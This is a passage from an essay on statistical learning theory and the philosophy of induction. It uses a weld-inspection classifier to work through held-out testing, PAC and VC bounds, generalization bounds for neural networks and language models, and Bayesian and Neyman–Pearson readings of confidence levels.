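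Peirce did allow people to test many characters at once if they listed them all beforehand. By his calculation, someone who tests 1,000 characters needs only about 25 times as many cases to make each conclusion as secure as if they had tested only one. For ten billion characters, 100 times as many cases are enough. He doubted that there would ever be so many characters to consider, and concluded that failing to predesignate is no great fault in a very large sample, because human imagination is limited. A learning procedure doesn't have this limit, and with only ten yes/no features it can have 2^1,024 hypotheses, or about 10^308.

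### Fresh cases

In another draft of the 1908 essay, Peirce added that the sample must contain none of the cases that suggested the hypothesis. If the inquirer follows all of these rules, he wrote, the proportion in the sample "probably approximates" the real proportion within some limit. He had already applied the rule against reusing cases in 1883, when he left carbon out of Playfair's tally.

Predesignation alone doesn't guarantee fresh cases. The engineers could fix their classifier, announce that they will count its errors, and then include the training photographs in the count. If it labels all 4,000 training photographs correctly, including them lowers the error rate from 20 in 1,000, or 2 per cent, to 20 in 5,000, or 0.4 per cent. Those 4,000 successes provide no evidence, because training selected the classifier for fitting those photographs.

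A held-out test sample serves the same purpose as Peirce's rule, and the engineers obeyed the rule when they set aside 1,000 photographs before training. Peirce, however, described an inquirer who has a hypothesis first and then collects a fair sample from the class concerned. The engineers instead split a single collection of photographs at random, as is common. The split makes the test photographs fresh and a fair sample of the collection, but it can't make the collection a fair sample of the welds that the manufacturer will photograph next year.

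### The guarantee for one fixed hypothesis

Suppose that the engineers have fixed a hypothesis and now draw m fresh cases at random. If its true error is ε, it gets each case right with probability 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so these probabilities multiply, and it gets all m right with probability

(1 − ε)^m

If a hypothesis has a true error of ε or more, the probability that it passes m tests without a failure is at most (1 − ε)^m.

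To support "error below 1 per cent" at 95 per cent confidence, the engineers need the smallest number of tests, m, for which 0.99^m is at most 0.05. This value is 0.05004 for 298 tests and 0.0495 for 299, so they need 299. If the classifier passes them all, either its true error is below 1 per cent or a result has occurred that had less than a one in twenty chance of happening.

| To support a true error below | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
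|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence is cheap, but a tenfold reduction in the error limit takes about ten times as many tests.

Peirce's demand that people decide the number of draws in advance applies here too. With one failure allowed, the engineers would need 473 tests to support the same conclusion. Suppose they plan on 299, see one failure, and carry on to 473, accepting the classifier if there are no more. A classifier with a true error of exactly 1 per cent could then be accepted either by passing the first 299 tests or by failing one of them and passing the remaining 174. Its chance of being accepted is about 7.6 per cent, rather than the intended 5.

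Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, points out that results of this kind involve no set of candidate classifiers. He describes the test as a game in which a learner must commit to a classifier without knowing the test cases, then try to convince a verifier that learning has occurred. His only unverifiable assumption is that the cases are i.i.d. The 299 clean tests would support the same limit whether the engineers got the classifier from ID3, a network with millions of weights or a lucky guess like Peirce's about the stolen watch. The engineers also don't have to claim that the classifier explains anything, and van Fraassen's bad-lot objection doesn't apply because they aren't comparing it with any rivals.

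For this test, the engineers must set aside labelled photographs that they could have used for training. When labels are scarce, practitioners often prefer K-fold cross-validation. They divide the photographs into K parts, train K classifiers, each on all the parts but one, and test each classifier on the part it hasn't seen. Every photograph is then used for both training and testing, but the simple calculation no longer applies. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, warns against treating the K results as independent, because the training sets overlap. Cross-validation also tests K hypotheses rather than one, and the classifier that the manufacturer installs is usually not among them, because it is trained on all the photographs.

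### Twenty errors in a thousand

The weld classifier made 20 errors in 1,000 tests. For a hypothesis that makes k errors in m tests, the upper limit on the true error rate is the largest p at which k or fewer errors would still occur with probability at least 0.05. That probability is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k errors. For the classifier, the upper limit is about 2.9 per cent. The same reasoning in the other direction gives a lower limit of about 1.3 per cent.

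Many textbooks use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which anyone can apply with a pocket calculator:

true error ≤ k/m + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)), with probability at least 1 − δ

Here δ is 0.05, so the limit is 0.02 + √(2.996 / 2,000), or about 5.9 per cent. This is twice the exact limit, although the test results and the confidence level are the same. If the true error were 5.9 per cent, the engineers would expect 59 errors, and they would see 20 or fewer less than once in ten million samples. Hoeffding's inequality still doesn't let them rule out that error rate at the 5 per cent level.

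Langford's derivation shows where the precision goes. Write q for the sample error k/m. He first replaces the exact binomial sum by a larger but simpler expression, the Chernoff bound:

probability of k or fewer errors ≤ exp(−m × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))])

This raises the limit only slightly, to 3.3 per cent for the weld classifier. He then replaces the expression in square brackets by 2(p − q)², which is never larger. Setting the result equal to δ and solving for p gives Hoeffding's formula. Most of the increase in the limit comes from the replacement, because 2(p − q)² depends only on the distance between p and q. Error counts vary most when the true error is one half. In samples of 1,000, their standard deviation is then about 16, compared with 4.4 when the true error is 2 per cent. Hoeffding's formula uses the same margin in both cases, so the margin has to be wide enough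 for a true error of one half.

Peirce's 1883 formula for the "probable error", the margin that a sample's error exceeds half the time, depends on the unknown population proportion r. He obtained the formula's maximum by setting r to one half. For 1,000 draws, that maximum is about 1.1 percentage points, but at r = 0.02 the probable error is 0.3 percentage points.

| Method | 95% upper limit, 20 errors in 1,000 | 95% upper limit, no errors in 299 |
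|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Chernoff bound | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| Exact binomial | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Normal approximation | 2.7% | 0% |

When the sample contains no errors, the exact limit shrinks in proportion to 1/m, while Hoeffding's shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. Hoeffding's formula therefore requires nearly 15,000 error-free tests to support the conclusion that the exact calculation supports with 299. The exact calculation offers much less improvement when the observed error rate is near 50 per cent. In Langford's example, a forecaster who always predicts a dry day is wrong on 38 days out of 100. The 90 per cent interval for the true error rate is 26 to 50 per cent by the two-sided form of Hoeffding's formula and 30 to 47 per cent by the exact calculation.

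The normal approximation treats the error count as following a bell curve. Langford objects to its widespread use because it can be too optimistic when errors are rare. If no errors appear in testing, it puts the true error at exactly zero, whether there were 299 tests or three. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends the exact binomial limit whenever each answer is either right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality remains useful for graded losses. If the manufacturer counted a missed crack as 1 and a false alarm as 0.1, the binomial formula would no longer describe the total, but Hoeffding's inequality would still hold.

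The 2.9 per cent limit applies to a population with the nine-to-one mixture of the test sample. The engineers can repeat the calculation for each plant, provided they planned to before seeing where the errors fell. The exact upper limit is about 1.7 per cent for plant A, with 9 errors in 900, and about 18 per cent for plant B, with 11 in 100. If they decided to split the results only after noticing the cluster in plant B, they broke the rule of predesignation. The 18 per cent would then be a reason to draw a new sample from plant B, but it would not be a limit with 95 per cent confidence.

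### From classifiers to software

The argument also applies to a hypothesis that nobody learned, such as the claim that a program gives the right output for every input. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) explains that testers often draw inputs at random from an "operational profile", a distribution meant to match how people will use the program. If the profile is accurate, 299 random runs without a failure support a failure rate below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, just as they would for a classifier.

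*Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) applies the binomial calculation to the verification of physical systems. A reachable set is the region that a system, such as a moving vehicle, can get to from its starting conditions. The method estimates the set's boundary from sampled scenarios, then draws fresh scenarios and counts how many cross it. An exact binomial calculation uses this count to bound the probability that a new scenario will cross the boundary. The fresh scenarios correspond to the test photographs, and the estimated boundary corresponds to the classifier.

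Walkinshaw and colleagues ask when testers can stop. As random tests accumulate, later tests execute fewer lines of code that earlier tests missed. The researchers record which lines each test executed as a list of yes/no values. They show that working out which lines the tests can reach is equivalent to learning a Boolean conjunction, a set of yes/no conditions joined by "and". Known results put an upper limit on the number of examples a learner needs for this, so testers can calculate a limit on the number of tests they need before running any. The researchers checked this limit on 7,198 units of Java code and on an autonomous driver in a driving simulator, and found it reliable.

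Their limit, however, applies to unexplored code rather than to failures. A program can execute every reachable line and still give wrong answers, and Walkinshaw and colleagues cite several studies in which code coverage was a rather poor guide to whether tests would expose faults. The result they borrow also differs from the 299-test argument. It covers a learner that picks a conjunction after seeing the examples, so it must account for the number of conjunctions the learner could pick.

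## The view that PAC bounds justify the learning procedure

The engineers can test a classifier on fresh cases only after they have trained it, but they can calculate a PAC bound before they collect any photographs. The bound limits how often a learning procedure will return a hypothesis that fits its training sample but has a high true error. On this view, the bound justifies using the procedure, whichever hypothesis it returns.

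### Why a perfect training score proves little

The formula for clean tests, (1 − ε)^m, holds only for a hypothesis chosen before seeing the m cases. A learned hypothesis never meets this condition on its own training sample, because the procedure chose it to fit that sample.

Suppose that a procedure chooses among 2^20 hypotheses (about a million), all of them useless, with a true error of 50 per cent. Each hypothesis has a 1/2^20 probability of classifying all 20 training photographs correctly. With 2^20 hypotheses, on average one will fit all 20 photographs, and the procedure will return it. Engineers who then treated the photographs as clean tests of a fixed hypothesis would conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that its true error was below 14 per cent.

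Peirce allowed an investigator to test many characters on one sample if the investigator listed them all beforehand and drew more cases to compensate. A hypothesis class is such a list, because the designers settle it before anyone draws the training sample. The remaining problem is how many more cases a list of a given length requires.

### The bound for a finite class

Call a hypothesis bad if its true error is more than ε. One particular bad hypothesis fits all m training cases with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. If the class H contains |H| hypotheses, the probability that any bad one fits the whole sample is therefore at most

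|H| × (1 − ε)^m

The hypotheses don't have to be independent of each other for this step. That is convenient, because similar hypotheses tend to make the same mistakes. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), the probability is also at most

|H| × e^(−εm)

The engineers want this to be no more than δ, the risk they are willing to take. Taking logarithms and solving for m gives

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

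With that many training cases, the probability is at least 1 − δ that no bad hypothesis fits them all. In that case, any hypothesis the procedure returns that fits every training case has a true error of at most ε.

For 2^20 hypotheses, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the two logarithms are 13.86 and 4.61. Dividing their sum, 18.47, by ε gives 369.4, so the engineers need 370 photographs. Testing a single hypothesis fixed in advance takes 90 tests without an error for the same error limit and confidence. Choosing among a million hypotheses therefore takes only about four times as many cases as testing one, and each doubling of the class adds about 14 cases.

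The logarithm grows slowly, but hypothesis classes can grow very fast. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, applies the formula to inputs with 30 yes/no features. If the class contains only conjunctions, each rule can require a feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, which makes 3^30 rules, plus one that always answers no. About 752 examples are enough for this class. If the class contains every possible rule, the formula requires nearly 15 billion.

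| Hypothesis class | Number of hypotheses | Training cases needed (ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| One-feature rules on ten features | 20 | 153 |
| The class in the worked example | 2^20 | 370 |
| Conjunctions of 30 features | 3^30 + 1 | 752 |
| Every rule on ten features | 2^1,024 | 14,288 |
| Every rule on 30 features | 2^(2^30) | 14.9 billion |

Ten features allow only 1,024 different inputs, far fewer than the 14,288 cases. This fits the earlier count, in which the surviving hypotheses split evenly on every unlabelled input. When the class contains every possible hypothesis, the engineers can learn an input's label only by seeing that input labelled.

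The only information about the hypotheses in the formula is their number. Sterkenburg quotes Judea Pearl, who pointed out in 1978 that an arbitrary collection of rules would give the same result as an equally large collection of simple ones. If someone wrote down a million bizarre rules before the draw, the formula would still require 370 photographs. But a bizarre class is much less likely to contain a rule that fits the photographs.

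### Uniform convergence and VC dimension

The derivation covers only hypotheses that fit every training case. For the welds there may be none, because inspectors mislabel some photographs. The engineers can then replace (1 − ε)^m with Hoeffding's inequality, by which the sample error of one fixed hypothesis strays from its true error by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). Summing over the class as before gives

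m ≥ (1/(2ε²)) × (ln|H| + ln(2/δ))

For the class of 2^20 hypotheses, that is 3,833 photographs instead of 370. With a sample of this size, there is a 99 per cent probability that the sample errors of all the hypotheses are within five percentage points of their true errors. A class has *uniform convergence* if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size at which, under any distribution, all the sample errors are within ε of the true errors with probability at least 1 − δ. Sterkenburg borrows the phrase "what you see is what you get" for a sample in which all the errors are this close.

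Uniform convergence supports a procedure called *empirical risk minimisation*, which returns a hypothesis with the fewest training errors. The true error of that hypothesis is at most ε above its sample error. Its sample error is no higher than that of the best hypothesis in the class, whose sample error is at most ε above its own true error. The true error of the returned hypothesis is therefore at most 2ε above that of the best hypothesis in the class. The best hypothesis may still be poor. If every hypothesis in the class has a true error of at least 30 per cent, the returned hypothesis will also be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time.

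Theorists call a class of hypotheses *learnable* if some procedure, given enough i.i.d. cases, can find a hypothesis whose error is within any chosen margin of the best in the class, with any chosen confidence short of certainty. The number of cases required may depend on the class but not on the distribution. This is the PAC guarantee in its general form. Sterkenburg traces the label "pac-learning" to a 1988 paper by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird.

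Counting hypotheses doesn't work for an infinite class. For example, a class might contain, for every length t, the rule that classifies a weld as cracked if its longest dark line exceeds t. Then ln|H| is infinite. Yet on 1,000 photographs these rules can produce at most 1,001 different sets of labels, because two rules label the photographs differently only if some photograph's longest dark line falls between their cut-offs.

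In their proof, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis compare the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. If a hypothesis's error on the training sample is far below its true error, its error on the second sample will probably be higher. They therefore only have to count the ways the hypothesis class can label the two samples together, and that number is finite even when the class is infinite.

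To measure how fast the number grows, they asked how many inputs a class can *shatter*. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible way of labeling the set, some hypothesis in the class produces those labels. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. The length rules have VC dimension 1. They can classify a single weld either way, but given two welds with lines of different lengths, no rule classifies the one with the shorter line as cracked and the other as sound. Straight lines that divide a plane into two sides have VC dimension 3. A class with VC dimension 3 can label 2,000 inputs in at most about 1.3 billion ways, out of roughly 10^602 possible ways.

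If a class shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite. A standard example, which Sterkenburg repeats, is the family of curves sin(αx). It has one adjustable parameter, α, but a curve with a high enough frequency can match any labels on suitably placed points. The number of parameters is therefore an unreliable guide to how much a class can fit.

The central theorem of the subject, as Sterkenburg states it, is that four properties of a class always occur together:

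- The class has a finite VC dimension.
- It has uniform convergence.
- It is learnable.
- It is learnable by empirical risk minimisation.

For a class with VC dimension d, the number of cases needed for a margin of ε grows in proportion to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². The dimension must be finite because of how hypotheses can split over unseen inputs. If a class shatters 2m inputs and the training sample contains only m of them, the hypotheses that fit the sample produce every possible labeling of the other m, and these labelings split evenly on each input.

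Vapnik and Chervonenkis published the link between VC dimension and uniform convergence in 1971. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, approached learning from computer science and added the requirement that the procedure finish in a reasonable number of steps. A class can be small enough to learn from few examples even though no fast procedure can find a good hypothesis in it. Later in the 1980s, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues joined the two lines of work by showing that finite VC dimension is the essential condition for learnability in Valiant's sense when the distribution is unknown. According to Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, Valiant's paper changed the course of several scientific disciplines.

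### Valiant's urn

Valiant also thought his theory bore on Hume's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* refers readers to the fifth chapter of his popular book *Probably Approximately Correct* (2013), where he explains the connection using the example of an urn. It holds a vast number of marbles of at most five types, in unknown proportions. Someone draws 100 at random and notes which types appear. Valiant concludes, with 97 per cent confidence, that those types make up at least 80 per cent of the marbles in the urn.

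The figures come from adding failure probabilities in the same way. A type that makes up more than 5 per cent of the urn fails to appear in 100 draws with probability below 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. With five types, the probability of missing at least one such type is therefore below 3 per cent. Otherwise, every missing type makes up 5 per cent of the urn or less. At least one type has appeared, so at most four are missing, and together they make up no more than 20 per cent.

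This calculation is far more cautious than necessary. If the missing types make up more than 20 per cent, then all 100 draws missed some group of types with a combined share of more than 20 per cent. The probability of missing any one such group is below 0.8^100, and there are at most 30 groups to consider, so the risk is under one in a hundred million. By this method, 31 draws would have been enough for Valiant's 97 per cent. A PAC bound is an upper limit on the risk of failure, and the actual risk can be many orders of magnitude lower.

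Valiant drew two assumptions from the example. His *invariance assumption* is that the cases where someone applies a generalisation do not differ fundamentally from those it came from. For the urn, this means that the next marble comes from the same urn. His *learnable regularity assumption* is that some regularity exists and that a learner can find it with a feasible number of examples and amount of computation. The urn meets this assumption because it contains at most five types of marble. If every marble were a different type, 100 draws would reveal 100 types and leave nearly all of the urn unknown.

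Valiant's answer to Hume is therefore conditional on both assumptions. Someone who grants them can calculate how far to trust a generalisation, but the marbles already drawn don't establish either one. In 1703, Jacob Bernoulli told Gottfried Leibniz that records of past deaths would yield the probabilities of future ones. Leibniz objected to the equivalent of the invariance assumption, replying that new diseases appear and that no number of observed deaths limits what may happen next. Glenn Shafer uses this exchange in Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009) to question how many real problems satisfy the i.i.d. assumption.

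The manufacturer can make invariance more likely to hold for the weld classifier by controlling where it installs the program. Learnable regularity depends partly on the welds and partly on the designers, who have to choose a class that contains a good enough rule.

### Harman and Kulkarni's case

That issue of *Abstracta* is a symposium on *Reliable Reasoning* (2007). Harman, who had named inference to the best explanation, wrote the book with the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni. They proposed statistical learning theory as a response to the problem of induction.

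Harman and Kulkarni propose to judge whether a method of inference is justified by its reliability, meaning how likely it is to lead to correct conclusions. A popular alternative is that people should adjust their methods and their beliefs to each other until everything fits. Harman and Kulkarni agree that people reason this way but argue that the results are fragile and unreliable. They use "enumerative induction" to mean choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the data, which learning theorists call empirical risk minimisation. Without limits on the class of rules, this method permits every possible prediction about new cases. But if the class has finite VC dimension, one can calculate how much data makes it probable that the chosen rule is nearly as good as any in the class, whatever the background distribution.

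This gives them a mathematical result about an inductive method that doesn't rest on the method's past successes, which Hume's critics had mostly lacked. *Statistical Learning Theory as a Framework for the Philosophy of Induction*, a later chapter by the same pair, calls the theory "an excellent framework" for the subject. But the theorem assumes i.i.d. data, so it doesn't answer Hume's worry that the course of nature may change.

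Strevens (2009), in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, objects that a science built on such guarantees might explain nothing. His example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which Harman and Kulkarni discuss with approval. To predict the fitness of a new variant of a bacterium, the rule averages the fitness of the most similar known variants. This is fine as a rough expedient, but a science modelled on it would replace laws and causal theories with an enormous, ever-growing data bank that scientists consult for each prediction. Strevens wonders whether Harman in particular can want such a science.

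The objection applies to only some of the theory's guarantees. Harman and Kulkarni recommend nearest-neighbour methods because certain versions approach the lowest possible error as the sample grows without limit. But no sample size ensures low error for every distribution, because a rule that can store any labels on any points has unlimited capacity to fit. The finite-class bound and the VC theorem instead support using restricted classes, which may well consist of short, intelligible laws. However, the bounds are no better for such laws than for an equally small class of unintelligible rules, so Strevens is right that they leave out explanation.

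In their reply, Harman and Kulkarni say that the theory was never meant to be a complete account of induction or of scientific inquiry. They chose it because it allows mathematical proofs. Paul Thagard had complained that people who reason inductively also want understanding, and Harman and Kulkarni answer that the choice of hypothesis class can reflect that aim. This is sensible, but if someone has to build understanding into the class beforehand, the theory does not account for how scientists recognise a good explanation.

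Strevens also objects to what the guarantee covers. He says a defender of this kind of theory can't tell a nervous passenger about to board an aircraft that there is good reason to believe the aerodynamics behind its design, only that the aerodynamics came from a method that will eventually reach the truth. The word "eventually" is unfair to PAC bounds, which come with definite sample sizes, but Sterkenburg makes a related point about them. They describe what to expect with high probability before the sampling and learning take place. Afterwards, they strictly imply nothing about the selected hypothesis except that a reliable method selected it.

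Suppose that many manufacturers each draw 370 photographs and use them to choose a rule from a class of 2^20 hypotheses. At most about one in 100 can be expected to end up with a rule that fits all its photographs but has a true error above 5 per cent. Each manufacturer has good grounds for using the procedure, but it can't tell from the bound whether its own rule is one of these. Harman and Kulkarni reply to Strevens that the training data and the features of a new weld do provide evidence for the classification that the method recommends. They don't say how much evidence, which the manufacturer would want to know when making a safety decision.

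### Large neural networks

Shafer also complained that guarantees based on VC dimension require "cosmic sample sizes" before they become interesting. He was writing about the classifiers of 2009, and for large neural networks the problem is far worse. Suppose that the manufacturer trains a network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, on a million labelled photographs. The class contains 2^16,000,000,000 hypotheses, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11.1 billion. If the network fits every photograph, the finite-class bound limits its true error to

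ε = (11.1 billion + 4.6) / 1 million ≈ 11,100

No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound excludes nothing. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. The manufacturer would need about 222 billion labelled photographs to lower the bound to 5 per cent.

A well-known experiment showed that more careful calculation alone would not fix this. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) replaced the labels on a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten categories with random ones. Ordinary networks still learned to fit every image. A network trained this way can only guess on new images, but the same networks do well on new images when they learn from the true labels. A bound that depends only on the class and the sample size has to hold in both situations, so it can't guarantee good results in either.

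Any useful bound must therefore depend on which hypothesis the procedure returns. The finite-class bound gives every hypothesis an equal share of the permitted risk δ, but the shares can be unequal as long as someone fixes them before seeing the sample. For example, one can choose a code that describes each hypothesis as a string of bits, with no string forming the start of another. A hypothesis with an L-bit description gets the share δ/2^L, and a standard result guarantees that these shares add up to no more than δ. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a *compression bound*:

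true error ≤ sample error + √((L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)), with probability at least 1 − δ

With a million photographs and 95 per cent confidence, the bound guarantees a margin of five percentage points only if the network's description is at most about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes. The billion-parameter network occupies two gigabytes, so the bound helps only if training happens to produce a network with a far shorter description.

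*PAC-Bayes bounds* apply a similar idea to a procedure that returns a probability distribution over networks and draws a new network from it for each case. The penalty depends on how much that distribution differs from a reference distribution fixed before training. Theorists call the reference distribution a prior, but the bound holds whether or not the prior represents anyone's beliefs.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks with Many More Parameters than Training Data*, obtained the first such bound to attract wide attention. Their network had about 470,000 parameters and learned from 55,000 images to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The bound on the randomised network's true error was 16.1 per cent, while the network's error on test images was 3.4 per cent. When they trained on random labels, the bound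 rose to 135 per cent. Their method can therefore distinguish true labels from random ones, the two situations in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which a count of hypotheses can't do.

Researchers next applied PAC bounds to language models, which predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. A common measure of their error is the number of bits needed to encode the correct token. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) applied a compression bound to a version of GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters. They trained it in a restricted way that made it highly compressible, and obtained a bound of about 12.1 bits per token. Uniform guessing among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has an error of 15.6 bits. The bound therefore proves that the model learned something that carries over to new documents, but it is far higher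 than the actual error of a good model.

That calculation treated each document as one independent case. In a follow-up the same year, Lotfi and colleagues instead counted tokens, which are far more numerous, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied how such bounds change with size among models that make the best use of a given amount of computing. A common rule of thumb for such models is 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a bound of the simple form above adds about 53 percentage points to the share of wrongly predicted tokens if each parameter takes 16 bits, and about 26 if compression reduces each parameter to 4 bits. These margins are the same for models of any size because the ratio is fixed. Finzi and colleagues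 found that larger models nonetheless get tighter bounds, because they compress better and their losses vary less.

Researchers disagree about how much these results achieve. Sterkenburg reports the view that the standard theory cannot explain why deep networks do well on new cases. Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that PAC-Bayes and compression bounds do explain it, because large networks favour hypotheses with short descriptions even though they can represent almost anything. The bounds support Wilson's view that this preference helps networks do well on new cases, but they are still poor estimates of the error rate. A manufacturer with labelled photographs to spare would do better to test the finished network, because the limit that a fresh test places on the error rate doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

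Counting tokens also changes what the bound covers. Successive tokens depend on each other, so the proof can't treat them as independent draws. Instead, it takes the contexts in the training text as given and bounds the average error the model would make if each next token were drawn again in those same contexts. A low bound would be good evidence that the model had not merely memorised its training text, but it would not limit the model's error on documents it has never processed.

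## The view that only a prior yields the probability that a hypothesis holds

Every guarantee described so far comes with a probability, usually 95 or 99 per cent. The manufacturer will naturally read this as the probability that its classifier is good, but it is a probability about samples. Two statements are easy to confuse here:

- *Before the sample*: with probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure will draw a sample that does not mislead.
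- *After the sample*: given the sample it drew, the hypothesis holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

Only the statement made before the sample is drawn is a PAC bound. It treats the sample as random and the true error of each hypothesis as a fixed number. In the statement made after the sample is drawn, the photographs are known and only the true error is uncertain.

The confidence level of a procedure can differ greatly from the probability that its result is true. Suppose an engineer rolls a twenty-sided die. On a 1, she announces that the classifier gets every photograph wrong. On any other number, she announces that its true error is between 0 and 100 per cent. She will be right at least nineteen times in twenty, so before the roll she can claim 95 per cent confidence. After the roll, nobody who has seen the classifier label some photographs correctly would give either announcement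 a probability of 95 per cent, because the first is plainly false and the second must be true.

The same gap exists in real tests, though it is harder to see. In an essay on inductive logic, Dagli explains that a confidence level describes how often a procedure gives correct intervals over repeated samples. Reading it as the probability that one interval is correct requires a probability distribution over the unknown quantity. Bayesians supply this distribution and call it a *prior*, because it gives the probability of each hypothesis before the sample is observed.

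### One flawless classifier in a thousand

Bayes' rule, named after Thomas Bayes, whose theorem appeared in 1763, combines the prior with the sample. For a hypothesis h and evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / [P(e | h) × P(h) + P(e | not h) × P(not h)]

P(h) is the prior. P(e | h) is the probability of getting this evidence if h is true. The result, P(h | e), is the *posterior*, the probability of h given the evidence.

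Suppose a supplier offers the manufacturer 1,000 candidate classifiers. One is flawless and the other 999 each err on 1 per cent of cases, but nobody knows which one is flawless. Each candidate is tested on its own set of 299 fresh photographs and passes if it makes no errors. As before, a flawed candidate passes with probability 0.99^299, or 4.95 per cent.

| | Pass (expected) | Fail (expected) | Total |
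|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flawed | 49.5 | 949.5 | 999 |
| All candidates | 50.5 | 949.5 | 1,000 |

The engineers pick one candidate at random, and it passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is flawless is

(1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.0495 × 0.999) ≈ 0.02

So the test rejects 95 per cent of the flawed candidates, yet about 98 per cent of the candidates that pass are flawed. These figures are consistent because the first is a share of all flawed candidates and the second is a share of those that pass.

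A clean result is about 20 times as probable for a flawless candidate as for a flawed one, so it raised the probability of flawlessness from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent. But 2 per cent supports little more than the conclusion that the hypothesis "may hold". The same result would support a stronger conclusion if a larger share of the pool were flawless.

| Flawless candidates in the pool | Probability that one which passed is flawless |
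|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

The engineers can compensate for a poor pool with more tests. If one candidate in 1,000 is flawless, 981 clean tests raise the posterior to 95 per cent. Adding failure probabilities, as in the bound for a finite class, gives almost the same number without a prior. Each candidate needs 986 tests to keep the risk that any of the 999 flawed ones passes below 5 per cent. If the supplier had lied and all 1,000 candidates erred on 1 per cent of cases, the posterior would be wrong, but 986 tests would still keep the risk of a flawed candidate passing below 5 per cent.

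### Neyman's rule of behaviour

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson gave up asking how probable a particular hypothesis is. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they considered whether a group of stars that look close together in the sky forms a system or lines up by chance. They doubted that any test based on probability could, by itself, provide valuable evidence about one such group. They thought statisticians could instead look for rules "to govern our behaviour" that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run.

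For the welds, the rule might be to install any classifier that passes 299 tests and reject the rest. In the long run, anyone who follows this rule will install at most 5 per cent of the classifiers they test whose true error is 1 per cent or more. This limit requires no prior and holds for any supplier's pool.

Neyman (1957), in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, went further and denied that research ends in a special kind of reasoning. In his account, scientists think of hypotheses, deduce what each would lead them to observe, and then decide, by "an act of will", to behave in a certain way from then on. Peirce's later account of inquiry has much the same stages, but he called the last one induction and thought it showed something about the world.

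Neyman's example is an analysis of coat colours in mice by the statistician Ronald Fisher. Fisher found that chance alone had a probability below 1 per cent of producing departures as large as those in the data, and concluded that chance did not explain them. Neyman objected that this doesn't follow, because chance alone would produce such a result about once in a hundred times. In his view, Fisher had taken a calculated risk too automatically. The right level of risk depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be. In 1933 Neyman and Pearson had compared the problem with Laplace's question of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, where the answer depends partly on whether the punishment is death or a fine.

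The weld rule looks less attractive once we also count the good classifiers it rejects. A classifier with a true error of 0.5 per cent would satisfy a manufacturer who wants less than 1 per cent, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 tests without an error, so the rule usually rejects it. A manufacturer might prefer a more lenient test if a missed crack is merely expensive, but perhaps not if it makes pressure vessels, where a missed crack can be dangerous.

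A more serious difficulty is that Neyman's rule limits what share of the flawed classifiers the manufacturer installs, whereas the manufacturer probably wants to limit what share of the installed classifiers are flawed. If it installs every candidate from the pool of 1,000 that passes, it will install about 50, nearly all of them flawed, without exceeding the rule's limit.

Birnbaum (1977) describes the standard application of the theory, in which a lamp manufacturer tests a sample from each batch to decide whether to put the batch on the market. There is an actual long run in this case, because new batches keep arriving. But the manufacturer can also learn from its records what proportion of batches are usually bad, which gives it a prior. Someone judging a single classifier has no such long run, and no records from which to get a prior.

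Neyman did not think that statistics had to give such a person a degree of belief. He pointed out that people consider consequences as well as beliefs when they act. For example, he bought insurance for his pleasure trips by air even though he was firmly convinced that they would not end in an accident. This is sensible advice for the nervous passenger whom Strevens imagined boarding an aircraft, but it does not provide the reason to believe in the aerodynamics that the passenger had asked for.

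### Fisher's disjunction

Fisher wanted tests to support conclusions about the hypothesis in hand. Sterkenburg applies Fisher's form of argument to learning theory. The argument is that either the sample error is close to the true error or something exceptional has happened. We can reasonably rule out the exceptional case, so the two errors are close.

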